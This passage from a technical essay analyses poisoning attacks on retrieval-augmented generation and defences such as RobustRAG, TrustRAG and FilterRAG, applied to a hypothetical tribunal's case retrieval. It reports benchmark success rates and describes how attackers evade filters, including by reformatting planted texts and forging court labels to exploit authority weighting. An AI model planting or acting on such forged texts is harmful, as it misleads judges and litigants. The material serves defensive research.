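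Shen and colleagues had web search in mind, where a high rank is hard to fake because search engines have fought manipulation for two decades. A tribunal's retriever ranks texts by their similarity to the question, so a planted text that copies the question often comes first. Treating rank as a sign of reliability would then favour the forgery. The tribunal would have to replace rank with something the attacker can't control, such as whether the text comes from a verified issuer.

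### TrustRAG: suspicious clusters

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both fail when planted texts form the majority. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to handle that situation as well. Attackers often use the same prompt to produce several texts for one question, so the embeddings of those texts are unusually close together. TrustRAG divides the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes a cluster that is suspiciously tight. It also measures word overlap to avoid removing genuine texts that share a cluster with a single planted one.

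In the second stage, the model writes out information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares it with the remaining texts, discards conflicting material, and chooses which source to rely on. The table shows the percentage success rates of PoisonedRAG's texts against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

| Planted texts among the five retrieved | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clusters only | TrustRAG, both stages |
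|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 27 | 50 | 9 |
| 2 | 93 | 46 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 63 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 98 | 75 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 98 | 83 | 6 | 2 |

The first stage does little against a single planted text, which has no other planted text to cluster with. RobustRAG performs steadily worse as the number of genuine texts falls.

In the last row, TrustRAG answered 83% of the questions correctly even though all five texts were false. Those answers probably came from the model's own knowledge. It could already answer 70% of the questions without retrieval, and writing out what it knew first may have helped with some others. The model may have no such knowledge of a local tribunal's decisions. TrustRAG's second stage might even discard a genuine decision because it conflicts with the model's general idea of landlord and tenant law.

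TrustRAG takes about twice as long as a system with no defence. Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long as the undefended system, while Xiang and colleagues report 1.2 to 3.7 times. The difference may come from whether RobustRAG generates its separate answers in parallel.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared these methods under common conditions in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets, with 100 target questions per type of attack. GPT-4o mini answered each question using the top five retrieved texts. Seven of the attacks aimed to produce a chosen false answer, and six aimed to make the system refuse to answer.

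Two of the defences try to detect bad texts, by unnatural wording or by unusually long embeddings. Another rewords the question before the search. InstructRAG makes the model explain how the texts support its answer and lets it fall back on its own knowledge. AstuteRAG, which appeared earlier, merges that knowledge with the retrieved texts. These are the results on Natural Questions, in percentages, with the version of CorruptRAG that a language model had rewritten to sound natural:

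| Defence | PoisonedRAG success | CorruptRAG success | Correct answers under CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 88 | 4 |
| Detecting unnatural wording | 60 | 89 | 4 |
| Detecting long embeddings | 61 | 89 | 4 |
| Rewording the question | 62 | 83 | 4 |
| AstuteRAG | 58 | 69 | 23 |
| InstructRAG | 57 | 62 | 37 |
| RobustRAG | 31 | 26 | 46 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 4 | 70 |

The two detectors and the rewording barely helped here. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did much better against attacks that try to cause refusals, cutting one attack's success rate from 87% to 1% or less, probably because a model that falls back on its own knowledge can still answer.

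The comparison puts RobustRAG at a disadvantage. The retrieval scores imply that planted texts held nearly all five places on average, which left RobustRAG almost no genuine answers to count. It would better resist an attacker who can plant only one or two texts.

Zhang and colleagues also built ten expanded question sets by adding correct texts to the databases, either 5 or 30 for each target question. The next table covers Natural Questions, again in percentages.

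| Measure | Original | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 correct texts added per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG success, no defence | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG success, no defence | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| Correct answers under PoisonedRAG, no defence | 27 | 65 | 89 |
| Correct answers under PoisonedRAG, with TrustRAG | 68 | 71 | 73 |

The medium expansion added 500 texts to a database of 2.7 million and cut PoisonedRAG's success rate by more than four-fifths. CorruptRAG held up better, as one would expect, since its planted text explains why the other texts disagree with it. It still succeeded 66% and 44% of the time on the expanded MS-MARCO sets.

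In the last column, TrustRAG lowered the system's accuracy by 16 points without reducing PoisonedRAG's success rate, which was 3% with or without it. Zhang and colleagues found from TrustRAG's logs that its cluster filter often removed all five texts, even when every one was genuine. The added texts came from one model and all began with the target question, so they probably looked like a planted cluster.

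That construction also makes the expanded sets an easy test for a system with no defence, because the researchers knew which questions the attacker would target and wrote correct texts that opened with the exact wording of those questions. A tribunal can't do this for a dispute that hasn't happened yet, and it can't write 30 new precedents to protect an old one. Still, the result supports the earlier suspicion that questions with few precedents are the most vulnerable.

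Zhang and colleagues also tested ten models on the original questions, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks much better than the others. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the main tests of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and TrustRAG used models from 2024 or earlier, so success rates may be quite different for current systems.

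### Attackers who know the defence

A certificate already accounts for an attacker who has studied the defence, but a filter looks for a feature of planted texts that such an attacker may be able to remove. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a layered defence cut PoisonedRAG's success on the full Natural Questions database from 79% to 1%. An attacker without access to the retriever then got all 500 planted documents past the first layer by changing only their formatting. Later layers could still have stopped some of these documents, but the study also found that layers can fail together when they rely on the same retrieved evidence.

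Some evaluations may overstate how well a defence works, because a filter can score well by spotting the question if only the planted texts repeat it word for word. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) checked whether the planted texts in 21 published tests contained the question verbatim. Those in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark did. The TrustRAG paper describes removing the question, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* found that the released code still adds it.

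In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Mistral Nemo 12B, attack success stayed between 1% and 14% with the question and between 1% and 11% without it. They also varied the style and logic of the planted texts to break up the clusters, and success reached only 9%. These results are reassuring about the full system, though the second stage may have provided most of the protection by drawing on the model's memory.

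*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, reports that PoisonedRAG's texts use words from the question and its answer unusually densely. The paper's filter, FilterRAG, has a small model answer the question from each text, measures this density, and discards texts above a threshold. A forger could get under the threshold by placing the false holding in a long account of the hearing. The filter might also discard a genuine decision that opens with a short statement of the issue and the holding, even though that opening would help the retriever find it.

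### One binding decision against nine others

All these methods treat agreement among texts as evidence of truth. This is reasonable for a fact like a film's release year, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. In law, however, one new decision can override many older ones. When the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, the databases held three decades of decisions that applied the old standard. If a system retrieved nine of those and the new decision, a majority vote would favor the overruled standard 9–1. This would happen without an attacker, and the margin would be large enough to certify the result.

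ReliabilityRAG would make the same error. It uses rank only to choose between groups of equal size, so it would choose two consistent decisions from a low court over one contrary decision from the highest court. The sampling version gives more weight to the top text, but with 50 texts, even the top one would appear in only about four of the 20 samples.

Voting gives less protection on new questions, which few genuine decisions may address. If only one does, a single planted decision creates a tie, and no vote can guarantee the result. RobustRAG's keyword threshold has a similar weakness. It is 0.2 × n, where n is the number of texts that yield an answer, so with five or fewer such texts it falls to 1 or less, and a word from a single planted text survives. Lowering the threshold keeps the system from discarding every keyword on ordinary questions, but it removes the protection when a tribunal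 has the fewest precedents.

Past cases can also reach opposite results without conflicting. In the earlier version of the deposit dispute that involved indoor smoking, a decision against a smoker and a decision for a careful tenant can both be right. A model that answers the new dispute from each case separately will get "keep" from one and "repay" from the other, and the contradiction checker will treat the two answers as contradictory. If most of the retrieved cases involve careful tenants, the system will discard the only one about smoking. The tribunal would need to check which cases apply before counting them.

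Votes may not be independent either. An invented ruling can spread from one stored decision to several later ones, each of which would then count as a separate vote for it. Seven genuine decisions that all follow one older ruling have the same weakness if that ruling is overturned. A fairer count would trace each decision to the authority it relies on and count each authority once.

Voting among past decisions fits best where none of them is binding. If a tribunal's own past decisions are only persuasive and come from different members who looked at similar facts, a 7–3 split is some evidence of its practice. The split is still only a guide, because the three minority decisions may be better reasoned.

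### Ranking by court, and forged ranks

An obvious fix is to give higher courts more weight. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, a method that adds a source's authority to its retrieval score. In a vote, a tribunal decision might count as 1 and a Supreme Court decision as 10, so one new Supreme Court ruling would correctly outweigh nine old tribunal decisions.

The weight is also a prize for a forger. With equal votes, the clerk needs three planted cases to reverse a 7–3 result. If the clerk can label one of them a Supreme Court decision, a single planted case that displaces a tenant's win changes the count to 6–13. Suppose the winning side leads by a weight of L, the attacker can give each planted text a weight of up to w, and each one pushes out a text with a weight of up to v. Then m planted texts cannot reverse the result or produce a tie as long as

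m × (w + v) < L

With w = v = 1, this is the ordinary vote. With w = 10 and a lead of 4, the guarantee doesn't cover even one planted text. Weighting by court therefore makes a system weaker than plain voting if whoever writes a text's heading can choose its court.

For this reason, Xiang and colleagues do not treat ranks and timestamps as reliable. Even accurate dates may not help much. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), which studies outdated rather than forged documents, reordering the results to favour recent texts lowered GPT-4o's rate of poisoned answers on legal questions only from 60.9% to 56.3% in one test and from 59.8% to 57.5% in another.

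A tribunal could avoid the problem by taking the court and date from its record of origin checks, not from the text, and by giving no rank to decisions without such a record. It should then sort decisions by rank instead of adding up weights, because no number of tribunal decisions can outweigh a binding one. The system would look first for applicable authority from the highest court, apply the usual rules on later and overruled decisions, and count votes only among persuasive decisions of equal rank. A clerk who could forge only tribunal decisions could not then change the answer to any question that a higher court had settled. A clerk who could also forge the record of origin checks would need only one planted decision to do so.

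The separate answers can be useful even when the tribunal ignores the vote. If nine texts lead to "repay" and one leads to "keep", the system can show the judge that one text so the judge can check whether it is a forgery, an exception or the new law. ReliabilityRAG would remove that text before the judge saw the draft.
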